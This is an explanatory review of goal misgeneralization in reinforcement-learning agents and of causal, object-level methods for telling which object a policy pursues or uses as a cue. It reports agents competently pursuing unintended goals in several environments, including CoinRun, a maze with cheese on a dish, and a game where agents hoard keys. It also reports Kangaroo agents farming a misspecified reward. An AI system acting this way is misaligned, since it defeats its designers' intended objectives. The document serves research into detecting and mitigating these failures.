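# Detecting goal misgeneralization through spurious object correlations with causal methods

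## Goal misgeneralization and the causal question behind it

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system stays competent in a new situation but works toward something other than what its designers intended. Researchers study it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions. Goal misgeneralization can arise when two objects always appear or move together during training. A policy that responds to the wrong object then receives as much reward as one that responds to the right object, so reward alone cannot distinguish them. Causal methods offer a way to tell which object a policy responds to, because they examine the effect of changing one thing while leaving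 the rest alone.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A generator makes each level from a seed number, so researchers can train an agent on as many different levels as they want.

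In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used the game to train agents from screen pixels with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common training algorithm). The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end. The team then moved the coin to a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. When they did collect the coin, they had mostly bumped into it on the way. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) had already described the same experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, under the name "objective robustness failure".

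The team also trained agents on sets of levels in which 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% had a randomly placed coin. They then measured how often the agents missed the coin because they died or got stuck, and how often they skipped it and reached the end. They reported these rates only in a chart, without exact figures. On the chart, agents trained with 2% of the coins placed randomly skip the coin roughly a third as often as agents trained with none placed randomly.

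Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report rates from a replication in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on the same number of levels and for the same number of steps as in the original experiment, then ran it on 50,000 new levels with the coin at a random position. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it almost as often, in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the remaining 3.63 percentage points come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their scoring differs from that of the original experiment, so the two sets of rates cannot be compared directly.

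### Failures of goal and failures of capability

A reward function R assigns a number to each step of play, given the state before, the action, and the state after. A policy's return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let R be the intended reward (get the coin), R′ some other reward (get to the end of the level), and π^R and π^R′ the policies that would maximize each. A policy π misgeneralizes its goal when

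- in training, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R
- in the new situation, π ≈ π^R′, while π^R does something clearly different.

Koch and colleagues use what philosophers call the intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. This doesn't require the network to contain a representation of R′.

Most people expect a neural network to show a capability failure on unfamiliar input, meaning that the policy stops doing anything sensible. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupt by changing the contrast. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned another agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. They also add to the definition of goal misgeneralization the condition that the system must be capable of the intended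 task in the new situation. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer make the jump to a relocated coin might be mistaken for one that was not pursuing the coin.

The two failures are easy to tell apart by eye in CoinRun but may not be elsewhere. For the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues tried a calculation that compares two explanations of a recorded path through a 20-by-20 grid. In the first, the agent is heading for a particular square, with occasional random steps. In the second, it reacts by a fixed rule to whatever cell it faces. The calculation assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that led to the goal's former square, and 0.0674 to a path that wandered until it reached a memorized route. But the team had scripted these paths to fit the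 two explanations, so the calculation has been shown to work only on clean cases. They also expect it to become intractable in large environments.

Both failures differ from a mistake in the reward itself, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. The report uses the coin experiment to explain the difference. CoinRun's reward was correct throughout, because the agent never received a reward for reaching the end of a level without the coin.

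### Why reward in training cannot separate two goals

In the training levels, the coin is at the end of the level, so R and R′ give reward at the same moments. If R(s, a, s′) = R′(s, a, s′) at every step that any policy can reach in training, then every policy gets the same return under both, and an algorithm that learns from rewards makes the same adjustments whichever one the designer intended. Neither more training on the same levels nor a better score can distinguish R from R′.

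The two rewards need not coincide exactly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (their name for R′) is also optimal for the true one. Suppose a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals, and training stops within ε of the best possible average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training may end with that policy. If the policy is then deployed where a larger share β of levels distinguish the goals, each by more than C, its average return can fall short of the best possible by more than βC.

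Their experiments give values for α. In one, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which shares its square with a dish in ordinary training levels. Policies reliably went for the cheese once the cheese and dish were apart in about 1% of training levels. In two other mazes, one with the cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, the standard method of training on randomly drawn levels needed around 10%. The threshold evidently depends on the task, and nobody can know it in advance.

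The argument shows that training may produce the wrong policy, not that it will. The outcome depends on the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck, but otherwise it almost always went to the star. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent trained on a yellow line likewise preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Koch and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent learns to run right because that is such a simple pattern of action. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment does not isolate simplicity as the cause.

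A little contrary evidence in training may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues trained agents that gained reward for eating apples, lost reward when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on episodes of that length. Its training had included rewards for apples and none for shields, but too little reward depended on the distinction. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

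### Seeing a coin and placing a coin

Recordings of a policy's play, like its score, can fail to reveal which object it tracks, because of confounding. A causal graph makes this problem visible, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. When two variables share a parent, that parent is a confounder, and as *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* explains, at least part of the statistical dependence between the two is due to it.

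Four variables can describe a single frame of CoinRun. E is being near the end of the level, C is a coin in view, W is the end wall in view, and A is the action, such as a jump. In training, the generator puts both the coin and the wall at the end of the level, so arrows run from E to C and from E to W. If a policy responds to the wall but not to the coin, an arrow runs from W to A and none runs from C to A. The coin and the jump will still be correlated in every recording, through the path C ← E → W → A.

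An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the policy jumps with probability 0.9 when the wall is in view and 0.2 when it is not, and the wall is in view in 10% of frames. Since the coin and wall always appear together, the recordings give P(jump | coin here) = 0.9 and P(jump | no coin) = 0.2, so the coin appears to have a strong influence. If an experimenter instead pastes a coin into randomly chosen frames, regardless of what else they contain, the probability of a jump in those frames is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The probability is the same if the experimenter erases the coin from all frames.

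The experimenter's quantity is written P(jump | do(coin here)). The "do" marks an intervention, which means that someone sets the variable directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. *Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as removing the arrows that point into the variable and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. Here, the intervention removes E → C, which breaks the only path connecting coin and jump.

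Sometimes one can work out the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. In this graph the formula is

P(A | do(C = c)) = Σ_w P(A | C = c, W = w) · P(W = w),

which averages over the wall's presence at its ordinary frequency. It calls for the probability of a jump when a coin is in view and the wall is not, and training contains no such frame. The recordings fit a policy that responds only to the coin just as well as one that responds only to the wall. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* puts the general requirement plainly: to predict the effect of setting something, one needs either an experiment or an explicit causal model of the system. For CoinRun's training data even a correct model is too little. Someone has to move a coin, or find levels in which it already lies elsewhere.

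In CoinRun the designers created the correlation, but a policy can also create one itself, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze and must go to the goal of that colour at the far end, for a reward of +1 against −1 for the wrong one. The agent can do this by remembering the signal. The maze does not tie location to colour, but once the agent has settled into taking an upper path after green and a lower path after purple, its location reveals the colour and it can forget the signal without losing reward. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, the agents slid from one path to the other and their returns, averaged over ten trials, dropped. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), contrasts this with earlier work on imitation learning, where the agent has no part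 in forming the correlation. Recorded play can therefore be full of correlations even when objects are well scattered in the training set, because the trained policy visits so few of the possible situations.

### What causes the reward and what causes the action

Two causal questions are easy to confuse. The first is which objects in the environment would change the reward if they were changed. In CoinRun, the rules of the game answer this, since removing the coin eliminates the reward and removing only the wall does not. The second is which parts of the observation would change the policy's action if they were changed. Neither the rules nor a good score answers this. When the coin causes the reward but something else causes the action, there is reason to suspect goal misgeneralization.

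Shah and colleagues' partner experiment shows the gap more starkly than CoinRun. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and the order of its visits caused the reward. During training, a partner bot often went ahead of it in the correct order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the mounting penalties. The agent's actions changed when the researchers changed the behaviour of one object, which is direct evidence of what the policy responds to.

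In CoinRun, the agent's actions diverged from its estimates of future reward. PPO trains both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the remaining reward. Koch and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in sight. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. If the wall had been the actor's goal, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times that it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Testing only the critic would therefore have identified the wrong object as the policy's goal. The *International AI Safety Report*'s description, that the agent navigated to the coin's original location, is also slightly inaccurate,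 because the agent did not stop at that location when it could go further.

It is less certain whether the network registers the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain which action to take. It asked mostly at the far right wall, and rarely when it met the misplaced coin. They also trained a separate controller to decide when to call the expert. When given raw images, the controller asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never with it absent. When given the agent's internal features, it asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, apparently guided by ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that those features do not capture the coin. They may be right, but a controller can also neglect information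 that is available to it, as the agent does in goal misgeneralization.

A mismatch between the two answers is a reason to suspect goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't prove it, because a policy can use an object as a cue without having that object as its target. For example, a Pong player that steers by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball may still be trying to win the point.

Work on a particular policy therefore starts with a suspicion that names the intended object, the correlated object and some behaviour that would tell them apart. The investigator then lists the objects in the scene with their positions and other properties, since a question about a coin is hard to express in terms of pixels. Recorded play is easy to search and shows which objects have appeared together. If there are several regimes, meaning bodies of data in which the objects appear together to different degrees,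 comparing them can rule out some candidates. Interventions on one object at a time come after these steps, because each requires a simulator or a robot and someone to set up the scene. The investigator has to interpret the results, as with the 59% in CoinRun, before trying a repair, and then run the same tests on the repaired policy.

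## Stating what is suspected: an object used as a cue or pursued as a goal

A policy suspected of tracking the wrong object may be using it as a cue or pursuing it as a goal. The policy uses a cue to locate something else or decide what to do next, while a goal is what its behaviour works to reach or bring about. If the usual correlation breaks, a policy that relies on the object as a cue should start to play badly, whereas one that pursues it as a goal should keep playing well but reach the wrong thing.

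### Predictions for a cue and for a target

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong, Atari's version of table tennis. The agents relied largely on the height of the opponent's paddle as a cue for where to place their own. That height is a good guide to the ball's height because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. When the team made the opponent invisible but left it in play, the agents scored about as badly as random policies.

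CoinRun is the usual example of an agent pursuing the wrong target, but its agent mostly heads right, and an experimenter can't move or remove a direction. The maze in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues put cheese on a dish is easier to experiment on because the dish is an object. The table below gives predictions for Pong and the maze. The intended object is the ball in Pong and the cheese in the maze, and the correlated object is the opponent's paddle in Pong and the dish in the maze.

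| Change to the scene | Policy relies on the intended object | Correlated object is a cue (Pong) | Correlated object is the target (maze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the intended object | Behaviour follows it | Paddle stays level with the opponent's and misses the ball | Mouse goes to the dish by a short route |
| Move the correlated object | Little changes | Paddle follows the opponent's away from the ball | Mouse goes to the dish in its new place |
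| Remove the intended object | Behaviour loses its direction | Paddle still follows the opponent's | Mouse still goes to the dish |
| Remove the correlated object | Little changes | Paddle moves without regard to the ball | Mouse wanders, or goes to something else |

A policy's behaviour depends on the correlated object whether the policy uses it as a cue or pursues it as a goal, so finding that dependence doesn't show which it is. Removing the object is especially uninformative because the resulting behaviour can look the same in both cases. A mouse that pursues a dish may wander aimlessly when the dish is gone, and so may a Pong agent that uses its opponent as a cue when it can't see the opponent. The test with the invisible opponent therefore shows that the agents needed the opponent's paddle, but not that they used it to locate the ball.

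Moving the correlated object reveals more when reaching it takes skill. A mouse that finds its way to the dish through an unfamiliar maze shows that it is good at reaching dishes. Delfosse and colleagues also ran a version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. An agent that kept its paddle level with the motionless one would be competently matching the opponent's position, even as it lost the point. The score would be low whether or not the agent was doing this, so one would have to measure the distance between the paddles to find out.

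Some evidence supports the prediction about removing the intended object. In a replication of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin always at the end got nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it, and their original agent missed it slightly less often. The coin may therefore have had a small influence on that agent.

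A failed cue can also produce competent-looking behaviour, which complicates the rule that bad play indicates a cue. In the T-shaped maze of Suau and colleagues, the agent's location served as a cue to which of two goals paid the reward. An agent that slides on the ice from one path to the other and then walks straight to the wrong goal looks as if it were pursuing that goal. The behaviour of the agent that followed a partner bot to coloured spheres is equally ambiguous, because the bot may have been a cue to the correct order, or following it may have been the goal. Even an agent that used the bot as a cue might have kept following it as the penalties mounted, because training may never have taught it to stop.

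Even CoinRun can be interpreted either way. Suau and colleagues say its agents use features of the environment as proxies for choosing actions, that is, as cues. Langosco and colleagues say the same agents pursue a different objective.

### Does a misleading cue amount to a wrong goal?

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong failure "goal misalignment", which they define much as others define goal misgeneralization. They also call it shortcut learning, the general term for relying on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data.

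There are good reasons not to call the Pong agent's failure goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues look for some non-trivial task on which the model performs almost as well as possible in the new situation, and an agent that can't return the ball doesn't obviously have one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly write that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions, not shortcut policies. An agent that tries to win the point but finds the ball by an unreliable method has only a shortcut policy.

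In an appendix, Shah and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. For example, one system was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and they suggest that its goal could be described as detecting rulers. Another classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there was not. Rulers and snow look like cues rather than goals, but both systems remained competent at detecting them. By the same reasoning, the goal of a Pong agent could be to keep its paddle level with the opponent's.

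Goal misgeneralization has its own name mainly because competent pursuit of the wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents. The agent that followed the misleading partner bot did far worse than a random policy, but a Pong agent without its cue does only about as badly as one. The Pong failure therefore seems better described as a perceptual shortcut, unless further tests show the agent competently pursuing something other than winning the point.

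### Agents and devices

The calculation that Langosco and colleagues ran on scripted grid paths was a test of their formal definition of goal-directed behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg introduced the underlying method in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule for reacting to inputs, and an agent when they describe it by the reward function that it maximizes. For a recorded path τ, Langosco and colleagues define

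p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

The first formula, for p_agt, calculates how probable the path would be for an agent pursuing each candidate reward function R, and averages the results using weights η(R) that the investigator chooses beforehand. The second, for p_dev, does the same for each candidate device d. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its paths. If the investigator considers agents and devices equally likely at the outset, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). Bayes' rule also gives a probability for each candidate reward function, and so for each possible target.

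Much depends on the weights. Suppose a policy takes ten steps in a straight line across an open grid and ends at an unmarked square on the edge.

- **As an agent:** if every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an agent heading for that square makes ten correct moves in a row with probability 1/11. With four equally likely candidate goals, p_agt is about 1/44.
- **As a device:** the device chooses among four moves according to the cell ahead and its last move, which are the same at every step. If all possible probabilities for those moves are equally likely beforehand, p_dev is 1/286.

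The probability that the path came from an agent is then about 0.87. If the candidate goals are instead all 400 squares of a 20-by-20 grid, p_agt drops to about 1/4,400 and the probability to about 0.06, even though the policy is the same. Orseau and colleagues used four goals in their experiments, while Langosco and colleagues used every accessible square. With longer paths around obstacles, the evidence can outweigh this difference, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing useful weights is generally hard. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also uses Bayes' rule to classify policies, which again requires a choice of weights. It starts from a uniform distribution over reward functions and discusses weighting them by description length instead.

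The verdict "device" can also be misleading, because it may mean only that none of the listed goals fits. Orseau and colleagues tested a path of 100 random moves and got a probability of 0.92 that it came from a device, although neither description explained the path well. A Pong agent that had lost its cue might also be classified as a device, even if it was still trying to win the point.

Some systems can be described equally well as devices or as agents. Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat, for which the device description ("if the temperature is too low, start heating") is about as long as the agent description ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). A paddle that follows another paddle seems similar. "Move up if the opponent is higher" and "stay level with the opponent" are about equally simple, so the method may not be able to settle the argument over Pong. A system that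 doesn't plan can still be better described as an agent. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play at a high level without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

The definition also leaves open what counts as low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a reference point that could help, the value attained if no agent is deployed, which it calls the baseline value. Performance below the baseline is detrimental, and performance above it may be beneficial even if far from optimal. By this standard, a CoinRun agent that misses many coins is only suboptimal, because without an agent nobody would collect any. The agent that followed the misleading bot into mounting penalties was detrimental, though Langosco and colleagues' definition could apply to both agents.

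### A colour channel instead of an object

The hypotheses so far assume that the investigator and the policy divide the scene into the same objects. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how this assumption can fail. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the line blocked the way to the gem. This suggests that the agent had learned to pursue yellow things rather than lines, but only if it divides the scene into the same objects as the investigator.

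In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek investigated this conclusion by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first found that the original test was flawed, because shrinking the image to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel view made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth. They therefore drew new objects in pure colours and used a 5-by-5 maze without dead ends, where an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other.

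Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. They measured capability by episode length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

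Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many preferred it to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost their ability to navigate. Neither a preference for yellow nor a preference for lines explains all of these results.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents detect the goal through one colour channel. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. In the green channel, a green line is identical to the yellow line from training, whereas a red line doesn't stand out. An agent that relies on the green channel will therefore seem to prefer shape in one test and colour in the other. Training favours neither the red nor the green channel, because the yellow line appears in both.

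Further tests on a black background partly supported this explanation. Agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference. Across agents, preference for green lines over red lines accounted for just over half of the variation in preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may also have mattered to it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

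These agents had a target in the sense that they competently went to something. But a hypothesis that named "the gem" or "yellow" would have given wrong predictions once the line turned green. An investigator should therefore vary an object's properties as well as its position, and check how the image encodes them. The results apply only to the policy tested, since retraining with another seed can reverse the preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their simple maze may not have been diverse enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

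### Collecting a means as if it were the end

The correlated object can be relevant to the task. Langosco and colleagues, following an idea by Matthew Barnett, adapted a maze game so that an agent collects keys and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

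In the test levels, the agent delayed its reward by collecting all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this because keys provided a more frequent signal than chests during training.

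Unlike the dish in the cheese maze, a key causes reward, because the agent can't open any chest without one. Testing whether keys affect the reward therefore wouldn't expose the problem. One could instead give the agent enough keys for every chest and see whether it still goes after keys it doesn't need.

The agent may instead have wanted to open chests and hoarded keys because it had learned that they were always scarce. A level with keys and no chests could help to distinguish these explanations, since an agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would have no reason to collect any. The agent's attempts to reach the inventory suggest a perceptual error too, because it apparently treated a picture of a key as a key it could pick up. The same policy can thus have both a wrong target and a misleading cue.

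The comparison of agents and devices can also misclassify an agent that alternates between keys and chests. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted better when they assumed that an agent has a single goal throughout, but the agent description fitted far better when they allowed the goal to change.

### When the reward is at fault

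In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead. They report that punching monkeys earns more total reward than climbing to the joey, so the agents were doing what the reward encouraged, even though their behavior looks like another case of pursuing the wrong object (monkeys instead of the joey).

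Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives that help to locate such a fault: the one the designers want, the one they build into the reward, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. In CoinRun, the reward matches what the designers want, but the system behaves as if it had a different objective. The fault in Kangaroo is in the reward, because the system does what it is rewarded for and that is not what the designers want.

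An investigator can check for a misspecified reward by looking at the training reward during the unwanted behaviour. Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a misspecified reward scores well while misbehaving, whereas one that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly. Kangaroo agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on lists of objects, without extra guidance, averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, but did not complete the level. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, gets no reward when it runs past the coin. This check can't distinguish an object used as a cue from one pursued as a goal, because the score is low in both cases, but it can show that the problem lies in the reward before anyone moves any objects.

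Testing the objects in Kangaroo would correctly show that the monkeys influence the agent's actions, but not that the reward needs to change. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, the agents completed the level. They averaged 4,050 points, more than the agents that stayed below to punch monkeys. The comparison is imperfect because the agents with the added reward also had fewer inputs and moves, and the scores of those without it varied widely between runs. Still, it suggests that the punching agents may have missed a higher-scoring way to play, in which case the original reward was only part of the problem.

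## Describing what the policy sees as a set of objects

A hypothesis such as "the policy follows the opponent's paddle" refers to an object, but a policy that plays from the screen receives only pixels. An Atari agent usually gets the last four frames in grayscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. An experimenter can set any of these numbers, but changing one only adds a speck to the picture and doesn't move the ball. To move the ball, the experimenter has to erase it and redraw it elsewhere in all four frames, so that it still seems to follow a possible path.

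An object-level state lists the objects in a scene, along with properties such as position, speed and colour. Twelve numbers cover most of what matters in Pong: the horizontal and vertical positions of the ball and both paddles in the last two frames. An experimenter can change any of these numbers and use them to state hypotheses.

### Why pixels make poor causal variables

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) argues that pixels constitute the ball in an image, as atoms constitute a table, and do not cause it. One thing can cause another only if someone could change them separately, at least to some extent, and nobody can move the ball in an image without changing pixels. A causal graph with arrows from pixels to "ball" would therefore be a mistake.

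The main example involves confounding, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. A hidden variable puts a vertical bar in some images and also makes some behaviour T more likely. The bar therefore predicts T, but drawing one into an image does not make T more likely.

Chalupka and colleagues use this idea to define a visual cause without naming any objects. They write P(T | man(I = i)) for the probability of the behaviour T when someone replaces the image with image i and changes nothing else. Two images belong to the same class if they give the same probability, and the visual cause is the variable that records an image's class. The definition suits a policy well, since an investigator can feed the network any image and read off the probability of each action. But the classes may have no short description. For example, "all images in which the policy moves up with probability 0.9" correctly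 describes what causes the move but doesn't help an investigator decide whether the policy relies on the ball.

Objects provide variables that people can name and recognize in a new scene, but someone has to choose the variables. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that causal discovery traditionally assumes the variables are given, whereas images do not come divided into objects. *Causal Triplet* (2023) adds that it is unclear when, and to what extent, objects can serve as causal variables.

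### Reading objects from a game's memory

The most accurate list of objects usually comes from the program that draws them. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built versions of Atari games that output a list of objects at every step, with each object's category, position, size and colour. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, but the bytes aren't labelled. The team had people, random policies and trained agents play the games while a simpler program located objects on the screen by their colours. They then looked for correlations between the objects' properties and each byte. They could also intervene by changing a byte and seeing what changed on the screen. As with a policy, intervening helps separate cause from correlation, since two bytes may rise and fall together when only one of them sets the ball's position.

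To check the objects read from memory, the researchers compared them with objects found by colour, and counted a match if the two positions were within 5 pixels. They report F1 scores, which drop when a method misses objects or detects false ones. Across seven games, the memory method averaged 93.9%, against 77.3% for SPOC and 31.5% for SPACE, two neural networks that discover objects without labels. In Pong, SPACE scored 10.7%. Atari objects are often just a few pixels, which makes them hard for networks to detect.

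Some of the remaining disagreements arise because the memory contains objects that are not on the screen. Ghosts in MsPacman blink, objects overlap, and many games stop drawing some objects for a few frames after the player dies. The memory method keeps these objects in the list, which is convenient for tracking, but an investigator may then credit a policy with information it did not have in that frame.

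A more serious problem is that the list can leave out objects that matter to the policy. *OCAtari* defines objects as small elements the agent can interact with, and treats walls and mazes as background. By that definition, a list for CoinRun would include the coin and the enemies but not the wall at the end of the level, which is one of the main candidates for the goal the agent actually learned. *OCAtari* can also remove on-screen displays such as scores. In the game with keys and chests, a similar filter would remove the inventory, which the agent sometimes tried to reach.

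Researchers were still reading objects from game memory in 2026. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 13 Atari games with objects from *OCAtari*. They acknowledge assuming a perfect extractor and call for research on how detection quality affects such agents. *JAXtari* (2026) instead reimplements the games by hand, so positions and velocities come directly from the game state and researchers can easily change the rules. A policy trained on the original game might behave differently in a reimplementation, so researchers would have to check that the two versions match before testing it there.

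### Detectors and slots

A real robot's camera images don't come with game memory, so researchers often use a detector, a network trained to find objects in images. In *SegDAC* (2025), a detector receives a short list of words such as "robot", "cube" and "background" and draws a box around each match. A second network then outlines the object in each box without using the label, so a wrong label does not affect the outline. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a more general model that finds every object matching a short noun phrase and tracks each one through a video.

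Detectors of this kind find only the objects named in their prompts, so one prompted with "robot" and "cube" will miss a shadow or table edge that the policy relies on. Other systems need even more preparation. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports that two recent object-based agents, FOCUS and OC-STORM, depend on annotated outlines of the objects.

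Slot methods find objects without being given their names or outlines. A network divides the image into patches and describes each patch with a vector. Slot Attention, the mechanism behind most of these methods, then distributes the patches among a fixed number of vectors called slots. Each patch's weights across the slots sum to one, so a patch that counts heavily towards one slot counts little towards the others. The network learns by reconstructing the image, or features of it, from the slots. If training works as intended, each slot describes one object.

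*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that learns by imitation. Slot Attention compresses 196 patches per camera view into seven slots. In one episode, 122 patches went to a slot for the tabletop, while smaller slots closely matched the cube and the goal marker. According to the paper, this bottleneck prevents a policy from using statistics of the whole scene, such as backgrounds and goal positions that varied together in training. That may be true of textures and backgrounds, but if the cube and the goal marker always moved together, two accurate slots would preserve the correlation.

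Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, found that training with the wrong number of slots causes the model to split single objects or merge separate ones. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) explains that splitting happens because training puts no explicit pressure on the network to use one slot per object, and proposes starting with few slots and adding more later. Merging is worse for a causal test, because an investigator who replaces a slot containing both the ball and a paddle changes two objects and cannot tell which one mattered.

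Slots have done poorly in recent comparisons. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that pretrained segmentation models, which outline whatever is in an image, separate objects better than the latest slot methods. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) used everyday photographs to test how much information about each object a linear predictor could recover from the slots. With seven slots, the predictor explained 44 to 56% of the variation in objects' positions, depending on the method and the direction. At 50%, its typical error is still about 70% as large as that of always guessing the average position. With 64 or 144 slots, it explained 65 to 69%. Averaging the original image features within each slot's outline mostly worked as well or better, so the loss comes partly from how slots encode objects. A nonlinear predictor might recover more, and game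 frames are simpler than photographs, but positions this uncertain would be a poor basis for deciding whether a paddle follows a ball.

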